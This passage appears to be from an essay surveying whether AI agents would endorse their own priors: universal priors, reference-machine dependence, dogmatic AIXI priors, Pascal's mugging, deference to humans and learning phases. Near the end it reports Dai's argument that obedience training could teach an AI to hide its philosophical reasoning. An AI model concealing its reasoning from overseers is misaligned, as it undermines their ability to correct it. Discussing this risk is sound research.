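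Paradoxes can arise even without a definition of truth. Let *P* be the agent's probabilities, and let *G* be a sentence equivalent to "*P*(*G*) is below 0.3". Suppose the agent knows its probabilities exactly, so that it is certain of every true comparison between one of them and a fixed number. If *P*(*G*) is below 0.3, the agent is certain of this and therefore of *G*, so *P*(*G*) is 1, which is a contradiction. If *P*(*G*) is 0.3 or more, the agent is certain that *G* is false, so *P*(*G*) is 0, which is also a contradiction.

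Christiano, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a solution at a workshop held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) reports that although a language can't contain its own truth predicate, it can contain its own subjective probability function. Their principle allows the agent a small tolerance, which can be as narrow as we like but never zero:

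$$a < P(\varphi) < b \;\Longrightarrow\; P\big(a < P(\varphi) < b\big) = 1$$

The agent can now give *G* a probability of exactly 0.3. It is certain that *P*(*G*) lies between 0.299 and 0.301, but gives a probability of 30% to *P*(*G*) being below 0.3, which is the same as giving *G* a probability of 30%. No other value works. At 0.29, for instance, the agent would be certain that *P*(*G*) was between 0.28 and 0.3, and therefore certain of *G*. A reflective oracle handles the contrary program in much the same way.

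The proof shows that suitable probabilities exist but not how to compute them. *How to express self-referential probability* instead adapts Saul Kripke's theory of truth and leaves some sentences without a precise probability.

An agent can satisfy the 2013 principle, but it can't be certain that it does. If it were certain that it satisfied the principle and was coherent, it could follow the reasoning above and conclude that *P*(*G*) is exactly 0.3. It would then be certain that *G* is false, so *P*(*G*) would be 0, not 0.3.

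Christiano asked whether an agent could know that it satisfied some weaker principle. A later proof shows that it can. The weaker principle concerns the agent's estimate, *E*[*X*], of any quantity *X* that its theory can define and prove to lie within fixed limits:

$$E\big[E[X]\big] = E[X]$$

So the agent expects its estimate to be, on average, what it actually is. The proof shows that some probability distributions obey this rule and also assign probability 1 to obeying it. But the rule allows an agent to know itself rather poorly, because the agent's errors about itself can be large as long as they cancel out. For example, an agent that gives rain a probability of 40% could think its own figure is equally likely to be 30% or 50%.

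### Trusting a choice before making it

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) asks when an agent that maximises expected utility would not want to change its later choices. The paper says that a property tiles if an agent that has it isn't motivated to change it. Its simplest theorem formalises the argument that an updateless agent has no reason to become anything else, assuming that only outward behaviour affects the results. But no realistic agent can choose all its actions in advance, so it has to be able to trust its later self even when it can't predict what that self will do.

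An agent that chooses one action at a time can get a worse outcome because it expects itself to choose badly. In one example, someone asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, and asks again. The agent knows the rules and which attempt it is on. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice will be green with probability *g*, pressing green is worth 10*g* and pressing red is worth 5(1 − *g*), so green is better only if *g* is above 1/3. An agent that starts with *g* at 0.2 presses red twice and gets $5, so it was right to think it probably wouldn't press green. But it would prefer to rewrite itself to press green both times.

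In their main theorem, Demski and colleagues assume that no such traps exist, that the agent knows its own decision rule, and that each rewrite changes its response to only one observation. They also assume that, before making a later choice, the agent expects at least as much from it as the best option would give. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. *Tiling Without Omniscience* relaxes this last condition by letting the agent's expectation fall short by some amount. Any advantage the agent sees in rewriting itself will then be no larger than that amount. For the agent to trust itself fully, the shortfall has to shrink to zero as it learns.

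Demski and colleagues want an updateless agent to act as if it had updated unless it has a good reason not to, so that it isn't stuck with poor early beliefs. Suppose Omega lets you watch several flips of a biased coin before the flip that counts. Your best policy is to use those flips to estimate the bias if Omega's payment depends on what you would do after seeing those particular flips, but to ignore them if it depends on what you would do across all the flips you might have seen. The researchers don't yet know how to extend this approach to the results of the agent's own calculations.

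### Which beliefs do these results leave open?

The button example shows that an agent's beliefs about itself can give it a reason to change. Designers should avoid a prior that rules out worlds containing similar agents, or one that requires exact knowledge of its own probabilities. But these results barely constrain beliefs about ordinary things, such as the balls in an urn.

Leike and colleagues' solution works for every prior whose weights a program can approximate from below. If such a prior gives every hypothesis in their class some weight, it includes Laplace's rule, so an agent that initially favoured the anti-Laplacian rule could learn from a long run of red balls. It could do so because the designers chose such a large class, but much smaller classes also contain a grain of truth. Wyeth and colleagues point out that any Nash equilibrium gives a trivial solution, such as two players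 who always defect because each is certain that the other always will. Both are right, but neither could learn to predict a different opponent.

The 2013 construction can start from any consistent base theory that doesn't mention *P*. The later proof also needs a base theory that proves nothing false about arithmetic, but this doesn't restrict what the theory assumes about an urn. Let *R* be the claim that the first ball drawn will be red. If *R* is an axiom, the proof gives a distribution that assigns *R* probability 1 and trusts its own expectations, and if the negation of *R* is an axiom instead, it gives one that assigns *R* probability 0. Any weighted average of the two also obeys the rule for expectations, because the rule is linear, and still assigns probability 1 to the claim that it obeys the rule. A self-trusting agent can therefore give *R* any probability.

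Designers could even add the false axiom that the urn started with five balls of each colour. The agent would then be certain of this, trust its own expectations, and know that it trusted them.

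## Does the test favour simple hypotheses?

An agent can trust its own reasoning and still be certain of almost anything about an urn, so designers who want a prior that isn't arbitrary need another way to choose one. The main candidate is the universal prior, which goes back to work by Ray Solomonoff in 1964 and gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs. An agent that starts with a different prior has no reason to adopt this one by reflecting, so designers would still have to choose it. They would also have to choose which version to use, since there are infinitely many universal priors, one for each computer that could run the programs.

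### Weighing hypotheses by program length

Suppose someone feeds a computer random bits by tossing a fair coin, and the computer treats them as a program. The chance that the tosses spell out a particular 20-bit program is 2<sup>−20</sup>, about one in a million. For a 30-bit program it is about one in a billion. The universal prior gives a string *x* the probability that the computer's output begins with *x*:

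$$M_U(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-|p|}$$

Here *U* is the reference machine, a computer that can imitate any other, and |*p*| is the length of program *p* in bits. The sum leaves out any program made by adding bits to the end of one that already produces *x*. To predict what follows *x*, the agent compares the probability of *x* followed by 0 with that of *x* followed by 1. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that a string gets more weight if a short program produces it, and also if many programs do.

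Coherence alone requires a slight preference for simplicity. At most a thousand hypotheses can each have a probability of a thousandth or more, so if the hypotheses are infinitely many programs, nearly all the long ones must have tiny probabilities. Even an anti-Occamian mind can favour complexity only up to some length. But that length could be a trillion bits, so the requirement has no practical effect.

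Reflection does little to favour simple hypotheses. Under the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper, an agent loses one bit if it gave the actual outcome a probability of 1/2, and two bits if it gave it 1/4. Suppose an agent is certain of one hypothesis, and a universal prior gives that hypothesis a weight of 2<sup>−30</sup>. The agent expects to lose at most 30 bits over its whole future by switching to the universal prior. That small loss would protect it against being wrong, but the agent is certain that it isn't wrong, so it keeps its prior.

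### How much the reference machine matters

A program may be short on one machine and long on another. Suppose the shortest instruction that makes machine *U* imitate machine *V* is *c* bits long. Any program for *V* will then run on *U* if the instruction comes first. If *K*(*x*) is the length of the shortest program for *x*, known as its Kolmogorov complexity, it follows that

$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c \qquad\text{and}\qquad M_U(x) \ge 2^{-c}\,M_V(x)$$

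This is the invariance theorem. The same holds in the other direction, with a different constant. *Realism about the external world* (2026) reports that theorists therefore treat the choice of machine as mostly unimportant and prove only theorems that are true for every machine.

The constant doesn't depend on *x*, but it can be very large. The table shows how far a change of machine can lower a hypothesis's weight. The last column covers the case where the true hypothesis is that a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and the change lowers its weight by this factor relative to the hypothesis that the coin is fair. Each flip then provides about 0.029 bits of evidence for the true hypothesis.

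| *c*, in bits | Largest fall in weight | Flips needed to make up for it, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | A factor of 1,024 | 340 |
| 100 | A factor of about 10<sup>30</sup> | 3,400 |
| 1,000 | A factor of about 10<sup>301</sup> | 34,000 |
| 1,000,000 | A factor of about 10<sup>301,030</sup> | 34 million |

In Neth's example, an agent has seen ten zeros in a row. On a natural machine, the program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. On what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, it is longer. Suppose that on each machine the shorter program is 20 bits and the longer one is 30. If only these two programs matter, an agent using the natural machine gives the next bit a 99.9% chance of being zero, and an agent using the gruesome machine gives it a 0.1% chance.

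The name comes from Nelson Goodman's riddle about emeralds. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and someone has already observed it, or if it is blue and nobody has. Every emerald observed so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", and a language that has a word for grue but none for green makes the second hypothesis look simpler. The problem remains, and *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) still fixes a reference computer before defining its universal mixture.

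### Does an agent's own machine look simple to it?

Two universal machines can disagree much more than this. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller takes a string *s* of a million random bits. An ordinary machine almost certainly has no short program for *s*, so it gives *s* a probability of about 2<sup>−1,000,000</sup>. Müller then builds a bad machine that outputs *s* if its input is 0. If the input starts with 1, it runs the remaining bits as the ordinary machine would. The bad machine can therefore do anything the ordinary machine can, but it gives *s* a probability of more than 1/2.

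Every machine imitates itself with no instruction, so no machine is simpler than itself by its own measure. But the margin over other machines can differ greatly. The bad machine needs one bit to imitate the ordinary one, while the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the bad one, because the instruction has to specify *s*.

An agent with the bad machine could work all this out and still not want to switch. It thinks *s* is more likely than not, so it expects to lose about 500,000 bits under the logarithmic score by moving to the ordinary machine. An agent with the ordinary machine expects to lose only about one bit by moving to the bad one, because the bad machine halves the probability of every string other than *s*. On reflection, then, the agent with the stranger prior has a much stronger reason to keep its prior.

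### Letting machines imitate each other at random

Müller hoped to use these unequal margins to choose a machine. If unnatural machines are hard to imitate, then a process in which machines imitate one another at random should rarely arrive at them. The process starts with any universal machine and feeds it a random bit. Reading the bit changes how the machine responds to later input, so Müller treats the result as a new machine. If only one of the two possible bits would produce a universal machine, the process uses that bit.

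Repeating this gives a random walk over the universal machines. If the walk had a stationary distribution, meaning fixed proportions approached in the long run, each machine's share would measure how natural it was. Averaging over the machines, weighted by these shares, would give every string a probability that didn't depend on anyone's choice of machine.

But the walk has no stationary distribution. Müller's proof uses a series of machines that behave like a computer virus. The first reads its input in blocks of one bit, two bits, three bits and so on. If a block is all zeros, the machine turns into an ordinary universal machine. Otherwise, it turns into the next machine in the series and goes on to the next block. All these machines are universal, since enough zeros will always lead back to the ordinary one. But a block of *i* random bits has only a 2<sup>−*i*</sup> chance of being all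 zeros, so the chance that the walk never gets out is at least

$$\left(1-\tfrac12\right)\left(1-\tfrac14\right)\left(1-\tfrac18\right)\cdots \approx 0.29$$

Every universal machine can imitate the first machine in the series, so a walk that leaves the series can always return to it. Over time, the probability that the walk is at any particular machine falls to zero, so there are no long-run shares of time to use as weights for the machines.

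Some smaller classes of machines do have a stationary distribution. In Müller's example, every machine in the class turns into the same chosen machine whenever it reads a certain reset word. If the word is ten bits long, the walk always has at least one chance in 1,024 of reading it in the next ten bits, so it keeps returning to the chosen machine. Averaging over a class can also remove quirks of individual machines. If the class pairs each machine with another that produces the same output with every bit flipped, then 10111 and 01000 get the same probability.

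However, someone has to choose the reset word and the machine it leads to. Müller also proves that no class can be uniquely natural. If a class has a stationary distribution, we can relabel all its outputs using a computable rule that swaps strings, and the new class will also have a stationary distribution, with the probabilities attached to different strings. Müller compares this to describing a box of gas, where one physicist might list the particles' positions before their velocities and another might do the reverse, and nothing about the gas makes either order correct.

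Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on a machine must fail. This seems right for any method that uses only information about the machines. Someone who knew what the strings described might have good reasons to prefer one encoding, but that knowledge would have to come from the prior or from evidence interpreted using the prior.

### Why prediction can survive a bad machine

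An agent that only makes predictions can recover from a bad choice of machine. Suppose the agent is watching an endless run of zeros, and the shortest program for this on its machine is 30 bits long. Each time the agent considers a 1 at least as likely as a 0 and then sees a 0, the total weight on programs that fit the data falls by at least half. The all-zeros program always fits, so the total never falls below 2<sup>−30</sup>, and the agent can make this mistake at most 30 times. The anti-Laplacian agent had no such limit because it gave the right hypothesis no weight.

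*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives the general form of this bound. The number of mistakes on a computable sequence is at most the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. By the invariance theorem, changing the universal machine raises the bound by at most a constant *c*.

Neth explains why agents with different machines also come to agree about sequences that are partly random. Each universal prior gives a positive probability to every event that has a positive probability under the others. A theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then implies that each agent is certain that their largest disagreement about any event will shrink to zero. The theorem sets no limit on how long this takes, so an agent that has seen only a few emeralds may still expect the next one to be grue.

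A physical agent can only use a computable approximation, and Neth argues that approximations may lose this convergence. Each one gives zero probability to some computable sequence, and two approximations can do this for different sequences. As an extreme case, suppose Ann gives equal probability to an endless run of zeros and to a fair coin, while Bob is certain that the coin is fair. If only zeros appear, Ann becomes almost certain that the next thousand bits will be zeros, but Bob still gives this a probability of 2<sup>−1,000</sup>.

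Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart about agents like Ann, whose priors allow something that another agent's prior rules out. Such an agent must give some probability to the two of them moving towards complete disagreement as they see the same evidence. Designers could prevent this by using only approximations that rule out the same things, but then the agents could never learn from any evidence that one of those things was true. For any AI that someone could actually build, the choice of machine may therefore matter however much evidence the AI sees.

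### Why action may not survive one

An agent that acts can stay wrong even with a true universal prior, because its actions affect what it observes. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, has such a prior over environments that respond to its actions. At each step it acts, then receives an observation and a reward. It always follows the policy with the highest expected total reward, giving less weight to later rewards. Orseau (2010) proved in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* that AIXI can fall short of optimal behaviour, and extended the result to any fixed prior.

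Leike and Hutter show that a bad enough choice of machine can make AIXI follow almost any policy. They begin with an ordinary universal prior, ξ, and a computable policy, π, which could be as useless as doing nothing. They then describe an environment, ν, that behaves just as ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever does anything else, ν gives it no reward from then on. The dogmatic prior mixes the two:

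$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

The result is still a universal prior, because ξ gives every computable environment some weight and the mixture only scales that weight down.

If ε is 0.01, the agent thinks ν is 100 times as likely as ξ. Leike and Hutter scale total reward to lie between 0 and 1. An agent that departs from π gets no further reward if ν is true and at most 1 if ξ is true, so it expects at most 1/101, or about 0.0099. It will stick to π whenever it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. It could go on receiving 2% of the possible reward forever without trying anything else. It might depart from π if it came to expect little enough from following it.

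While the agent follows π, ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything it sees, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds at 100 to 1. The agent could learn whether ν is true only by deviating from π, which it avoids because of what ν predicts would happen.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, gave a simpler version with two environments, Heaven and Hell. In both, the agent gets a reward of 0.01 each time it outputs 0. In Heaven it gets a reward of 1 each time it outputs 1, but in Hell outputting 1 even once ends all reward forever. If the reference machine makes Hell more than 100 times as likely as Heaven, the agent always outputs 0. This happens if the program for Heaven is seven bits longer than the program for Hell, since 2<sup>7</sup> is 128. An agent that was really in Heaven would get a hundredth of the reward it could, and everything it saw would be consistent with Hell.

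This caution would be sensible if the agent had evidence of Hell, but here it comes only from the choice of universal Turing machine. Seven bits would make little difference to a predictor, raising the limit on its mistakes by about seven. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, AIXI earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly. If the policy π gets every third bit right, AIXI with a dogmatic prior follows it and scores 1/3, compared with 1/2 for random guessing. A similar prior can keep an agent playing one slot machine forever, as long as the machine pays something.

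One exception is an AIXI that cares only about its next reward. It does succeed at predicting sequences, because no threat to its later rewards can deter it. Another is an agent that looks further ahead as time goes on, in a class of environments where it can always get back to where it was. Meulemans and colleagues still cite the dogmatic prior as a notable case in which AIXI doesn't come to act optimally.

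### Would the dogmatic agent replace its prior?

The dogmatic agent wouldn't adopt Thompson sampling or build a successor that uses ξ, because it expects that experimenting would end all reward. It also wouldn't notice anything wrong with its predictions, whereas the anti-Laplacian agent sees its forecasts fail. Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI's estimate of how well its own policy will do converges to the truth.

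Leike and Hutter also construct an indifference prior for an agent with a limited lifetime. Every program on its reference machine begins with random bits that scramble the agent's actions before they reach the environment. The agent therefore believes its actions won't affect its rewards, so it considers every policy equally good. Like the satisficer, it is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable.

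Another way to compare policies is to grade them with someone else's prior. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence as the reward it would earn across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest score if the test's prior is defined by the same universal Turing machine as AIXI's. On a different machine AIXI may score close to the minimum, and on some machines a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum. The measure therefore has the same problem as Lewis's consumer magazines.

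Comparing policies without weighting the environments doesn't help either. Leike and Hutter prove that no policy does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. For any policy and any rival, there is an environment where the policy earns high reward and the rival earns low reward.

A designer could force the agent to explore, perhaps in a protected learning phase. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, an agent with an added rule for exploring, approaches the best possible performance on average over time, whichever machine it uses. But to do this, it takes actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. In a world with traps, even a sensible agent might refuse to become BayesExp.

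Leike and Hutter consider the machines behind these priors an unnatural choice, and suggest admitting only machines that can imitate a reference machine, and be imitated by it, with short instructions. With ε at 0.01, the dogmatic prior's machine can imitate the reference machine with an instruction about seven bits long. The instruction for the reverse has to describe the reference machine, π and ε, but it can be short if π is doing nothing. The rule would have to be strict to exclude this prior, and Leike and Hutter acknowledge that someone would still have to choose the reference machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) adds that if some class of machines is especially good for induction, that class can't allow arbitrary weights on other machines.

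### When payoffs grow faster than probabilities shrink

AIXI's rewards have an upper limit. If an agent's utility function has no such limit, a universal prior can leave it unable to rank its options, because their expected utilities may not converge. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, de Blanc (2007) studied an agent that gives every computable hypothesis at least some computable minimum probability. If the agent's utility function is computable, its expected utilities converge if and only if that function is bounded. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) extended the non-convergence result for unbounded utility functions to agents that interact repeatedly with their environment and care about what they perceive.

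A universal prior gives a program of *n* bits a probability of roughly 2<sup>−*n*</sup> or more. Let *B*(*n*) be the largest payoff that any program of up to *n* bits can produce. No computable function can stay above *B*(*n*) for all large *n*. If one did, a program could compute that function's value for its own length and then produce a larger payoff. So *B*(*n*) exceeds 2<sup>*n*</sup> for infinitely many *n*, and for each of these the payoff times its probability is at least 1. A sum with infinitely many such terms has no finite value. If losses are unlimited too, there are also infinitely many terms of −1 or less, and the running total never converges.

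Pascal's mugger exploits the same mismatch. Suppose the agent gives a threat to harm 10<sup>30</sup> people a probability of 2<sup>−100</sup>, so the expected harm is about 0.8 people. The mugger then raises the number to 10 to the power of 10<sup>30</sup>, which takes only a few more symbols to write. If those symbols add 50 bits to the program, the probability falls by a factor of about 10<sup>15</sup>, but the number of victims grows by a vastly larger factor.

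More evidence doesn't solve the problem, because for any record of observations there are programs that reproduce it exactly and then deliver an enormous payoff. Changing the reference machine doesn't solve it either, because that changes each probability by at most a fixed factor.

The self-endorsement argument compares the expected utility of a successor that keeps the agent's prior with that of a rival successor. If neither expected utility has a value, the comparison is meaningless. Considering only the difference between the two doesn't solve this. If the successors would ever act differently, some programs make a huge payoff depend on one successor's action and others make it depend on the other's, so the difference doesn't converge either.

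This agent can no longer say that its prior is the best available, but it can't say that any other prior is better either, so it passes the narrow version of the test by default. Even here, the breakdown gives it no reason to adopt a more reasonable prior.

### Is the prior or the utility function at fault?

De Blanc lists several possible solutions, including a smaller set of hypotheses, but suggests that the simplest may be a bounded utility function. The case against the unbounded utility function seems stronger than the case against the set of hypotheses, because unbounded utilities cause problems even with an ordinary coin. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins 2<sup>*n*</sup> units of utility if this takes *n* tosses. Each possible length of the game contributes 2<sup>−*n*</sup> × 2<sup>*n*</sup>, or 1, to the expected utility, so the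 total is infinite even though the probabilities are reasonable.

Changing the prior instead would have serious drawbacks. Its probabilities for hypotheses with large payoffs would have to shrink faster than any computable function, or it would have to assign zero probability to some computable environments. An agent that assigned zero probability to an environment could never learn that it was in it, however clear the evidence. The prior would also have to depend on what the agent cares about, since an environment that is harmless under one utility function may have enormous stakes under another.

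*Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* describes an argument for bounded utilities by the economist Robert Aumann. If utilities had no upper limit, then for any probability above zero, there would be a prize so good that a person should give up a long and happy life for that chance of winning it. The paper argues that this doesn't count against infinite utilities, because a long and happy life could itself have infinite utility, with nothing preferred to it. That reply doesn't work for an agent whose utilities are all finite but have no upper limit.

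A bounded utility function makes the sums converge, but it doesn't prevent dogmatic priors, which Leike and Hutter constructed for rewards between 0 and 1. It may not stop the agent from paying the mugger either. The agent that paid because of a one in 10<sup>20</sup> chance of harm to 10<sup>30</sup> people would refuse if it treated harm to more than 10<sup>12</sup> people as no worse than harm to 10<sup>12</sup>. The expected harm would then be a hundred-millionth of a person. With a limit of 10<sup>40</sup> people, it would still pay. An agent with either limit would have no reason, by its own utility function, to change that limit.

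## How should designers settle what reflection leaves open?

An agent will usually keep the prior it starts with, so designers who want it to have a reasonable prior can't rely on its own reflection to produce one. In the comments under Yudkowsky's 2016 Arbital entry on reflectively consistent degrees of freedom, Christiano said designers could either work out the right prior themselves and install it, or build an AI that adopts whatever prior humans would endorse on reflection. He thought the second approach was much more promising. Yudkowsky replied that it would only move the problem elsewhere.

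### Deferring to human judgement

Christiano favored deference mainly because it needs little extra work. Designers already need a way for an AI to learn what people would value on reflection, and the AI could use the same technique to learn which prior they would endorse. Until then, it would use an interim prior without trying to preserve it.

This avoids the self-endorsement argument only if the AI has an unusual goal, which is to use the probabilities people would endorse. Take an AI that is certain an urn started with five red balls and five white, and suppose three reds have been drawn. People would tell it to expect another red. An AI that wants to win bets for them will still bet on white, because it thinks white has a 5/7 chance and the people are mistaken. It will bet on red if its goal is to use the probabilities they would endorse, even though by its own prior it will probably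 lose. An AI with that goal can give up even a false certainty, because it is trying to use particular probabilities.

But the AI has to use its interim prior to work out what people would endorse, and Yudkowsky replied that Christiano was sweeping the unsolved problems "under the rug into whatever is supposed to be modeling the humans". He imagined a system trained to predict which acts people approve of. The most compact rule that fits its training data might be something like adding up the welfare of everyone affected. The system would behave well until someone threatened an astronomical number of people, and then it would pay, just like an AI given that rule directly. Designers could prevent this if they could see inside the system and already knew about Pascal's mugging.

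This can go badly if the AI's model of people is anti-Laplacian. Suppose it asks people about ten urns, and each time they say they would rather it used Laplace's rule. If it applies its own rule to their answers, it gives a probability of 11/12 that they will want the opposite for the eleventh urn. An AI that treats each answer as unrelated to the others learns nothing from them about the eleventh urn.

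Yudkowsky thought Christiano might be picturing a superintelligence with access to brain scans, which could predict people about as well as possible. Yudkowsky himself was picturing a less capable system, since nobody would yet trust a superintelligence. He also thought Christiano was assuming some other mechanism would catch a wrong prediction before it killed anyone. Christiano answered that he wasn't imagining superintelligences, and felt just as good about applying the idea to existing machine learning systems.

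Yudkowsky is right that a deferential AI still needs a reasonable prior about people, but this is a smaller demand than a reasonable prior about everything. Designers can ask people today whether an AI should pay a mugger, even though nobody can check the mugger's threat in advance. Deference can therefore correct bad weighting if somebody thinks to ask about it, though Yudkowsky's naive builder doesn't.

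Deferring to people does less to solve the problem of arbitrary origins, because the AI would inherit priors that depend on people's genes and upbringing. If Ann and Bob still disagree about the size of the universe after reflecting, somebody also has to give the AI a rule for choosing between their views.

### A protected learning phase

Another proposal is to accept an imperfect prior and control the agent's early experience. Operators override the agent's choices and steer it through enough situations for the evidence to outweigh its prior, and only then let it act for itself. This could help an agent whose dogmatic prior stops it from trying the actions that would show its fears to be groundless. If such an agent is in Armstrong's Heaven but thinks it is probably in Hell, the operators can make it output 1. It then receives a reward that is impossible in Hell, so a single forced action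 is enough to show the agent that it is not there.

Most false hypotheses don't fail so abruptly. Let *T* be the true hypothesis, *F* a false one that the prior favours, and *E* everything the agent has observed. In its odds form, Bayes' rule is

$$\frac{P(T \mid E)}{P(F \mid E)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(F)} \times \frac{P(E \mid T)}{P(E \mid F)}$$

If each observation is on average *r* times as likely under *T* as under *F*, then *n* observations multiply the odds by about *r<sup>n</sup>*. The table shows roughly how many observations the agent needs to give the truth a probability of 99%, if these are the only two hypotheses.

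| Prior odds against the truth | *r* = 2 | *r* = 1.1 | *r* = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand to one | 17 | 120 | 1,200 |
| A million to one | 27 | 190 | 1,900 |
| 10<sup>30</sup> to one | 110 | 770 | 7,400 |
| 10<sup>301</sup> to one | 1,000 | 7,300 | 70,000 |
| The truth has probability zero | Never | Never | Never |

If a prior is made a thousand times worse, correcting it takes only ten more observations when each one doubles the odds, but almost 700 more when each one raises them by 1%. So the quality of the evidence can matter more than the quality of the prior, and operators who choose informative experiments could correct even absurd prior weights fairly quickly. If observations leave the odds unchanged (*r* = 1), as they do for a dogmatic agent that acts for itself, no amount of experience helps.

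The last row covers false certainty, where multiplying odds of zero leaves them at zero. Even a very broad prior can have this flaw. *Probabilities are not the right concept*, a post on LessWrong, describes Wei Dai's example of trustworthy, benevolent aliens who say they have a halting oracle, a device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. No computer program can do this, so an agent whose prior includes only computable universes must be certain that the aliens are wrong. The aliens could answer a million questions correctly without changing its mind, because any finite list of answers is the output of some program. An agent that is certain each draw from an urn is independent, with a fixed chance of red, won't learn during the protected phase either.

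Evidence can remove the effects of an arbitrary choice, but only on questions it is relevant to. If a programmer picked the AI's prior about a coin's bias by tossing a second coin, enough flips of the first would make the choice irrelevant. But the learning phase wouldn't change a prior about a single toss that hasn't happened yet.

Bad weighting can also survive when a test would be too dangerous. One critic of the proposal imagined a prior that gives a lot of weight to a world just like ours, except that wonderful things happen if someone blows up the sun. Operators can't run that experiment. Nor can they rule out a hypothesis that the world will change completely on the day after the learning phase ends. It makes the same predictions as the truth until then, so its odds relative to the truth stay the same however long the phase lasts. Even forcing an agent to output 1 is safe only if the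 operators are right that it isn't in Hell, and they rely on their own prior for that.

The critic concluded that a learning phase is unnecessary with a good prior, because the agent would explore sensibly without one, and insufficient with a bad prior. The phase would be useful for priors in between that forced exploration reliably turns into good ones, but the critic knew of no proposal for such a prior. A defender replied that an AI with limited computing power can't immediately work out what even an ideal prior implies, so it would start with a distorted version and might need protection while it corrected it. This seems a good reason to include a learning phase, but it doesn't help designers choose the prior.

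### Learning to answer the question first

Deference works only if people can reflect well, and a learning phase works only if operators know which experience the agent needs. Dai thinks that before handing such questions to AIs, people should either work out how to make reliable progress on philosophical questions (solve metaphilosophy) or make AIs good at reaching correct philosophical conclusions by themselves. Dai's *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a list of neglected problems in AI risk, puts probability theory first among the philosophical ones.

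Dai describes a philosophical debate as a tree of arguments, replies, replies to those replies, and so on. If each argument had three replies, the tenth round of replies alone would contain 59,049. Nobody knows how much of the tree someone must explore before trusting a conclusion, and philosophers who have read the same literature still disagree. AIs could explore far more of it, but they might pursue the wrong branches or produce more than any human could read. People would then be tempted to let the AIs decide. Dai considers it "enormously risky" to go through the transition to advanced AI in this state, even with AIs that accept correction.

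The worry arises partly because training an AI needs either huge amounts of data or fast, easily obtained feedback, and philosophy provides neither. AIs might therefore speed up mathematics and engineering much more than philosophy, or even set philosophy back by making bad ideas sound convincing. Dai favours pausing AI development now to work on this, and argues that an early pause would make a later one easier. In June 2026, the research organisation Forethought interviewed Dai on topics including whether the wisdom of the most advanced AIs will inevitably lag behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science.

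Deference might make the problem worse. In *A Conflict Between AI Alignment and Philosophical Competence*, Dai argues that a competent philosopher should currently be uncertain what values are, and so can't be sure that serving human wishes is right. Training an AI to be reliably obedient could suppress this kind of reasoning or teach the AI to hide it. The argument is about values, but an AI trained to accept human views about priors might have a similar reason not to point out mistakes in them. A commenter suggested using one system to do philosophical research without acting on its conclusions, and others to follow instructions. This might avoid the conflict, though people would still have to judge the research.

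Bentham's Bulldog (the pen name of Matthew Adelstein) is more hopeful. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, he considers it reasonably likely, though not guaranteed, that AIs will do good philosophy even though the answers are generally impossible to verify. In another Forethought interview, he discusses training AIs to follow different principles of reasoning and seeing whether they converge. This would be a good way to expose arbitrary choices of priors, because if two AIs differed only in those choices, their disagreement would reveal it. But AIs that learned from the same text could agree because they share a mistake.

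Dai also sees a reason for optimism. Philosophy and strategy don't have to wait for experimental results, so AI might speed them up more than it speeds up science.

Dai's case is stronger for some flaws than for others. Designers already know that a prior should give some probability to a wide range of hypotheses, including ones in which the past is a guide to the future. Such a prior does much to prevent false certainty and the inability to learn, and designers can adopt it without a breakthrough in metaphilosophy. But nobody has settled how much weight a mugger's threat deserves, or which reference machine to use. If designers fix those choices before anyone knows how to evaluate them, the AI probably won't reconsider them.

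### What current language models do

Researchers can test how language models update by asking them for probabilities before and after giving them evidence. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, did this with seven models and 767 medical records. They showed a model some of a patient's measurements, asked for the probability that the patient had diabetes, then gave it the rest and asked again. They also asked how likely the new measurements were with and without diabetes, so that they could calculate the updated probability that Bayes' rule requires. For example, a model that starts at 30% and considers the new measurements four times as likely with diabetes as without should move to 63%.

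The models' answers typically differed from the calculated ones by about 24 to 50 percentage points (an average squared gap of 0.06 to 0.25). Every model except GPT-4o predicted the diagnosis less accurately after seeing all the measurements than before.

In a second experiment, the models gave probabilities for questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and then bet on the same questions at stated odds. Each model bet on the side its own probability favoured in at most 79% of cases, and the GPT models bet against that side more often than not. Pal and colleagues checked that the stronger models could bet correctly on a fair coin, so a failure to understand betting doesn't explain this. The models also mostly chose the same side when told to maximise a different utility function, so their bets were fairly stable even though they didn't follow from the models' stated beliefs. It is therefore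 hard to say whether the stated beliefs or the bets, if either, reveal a model's prior.

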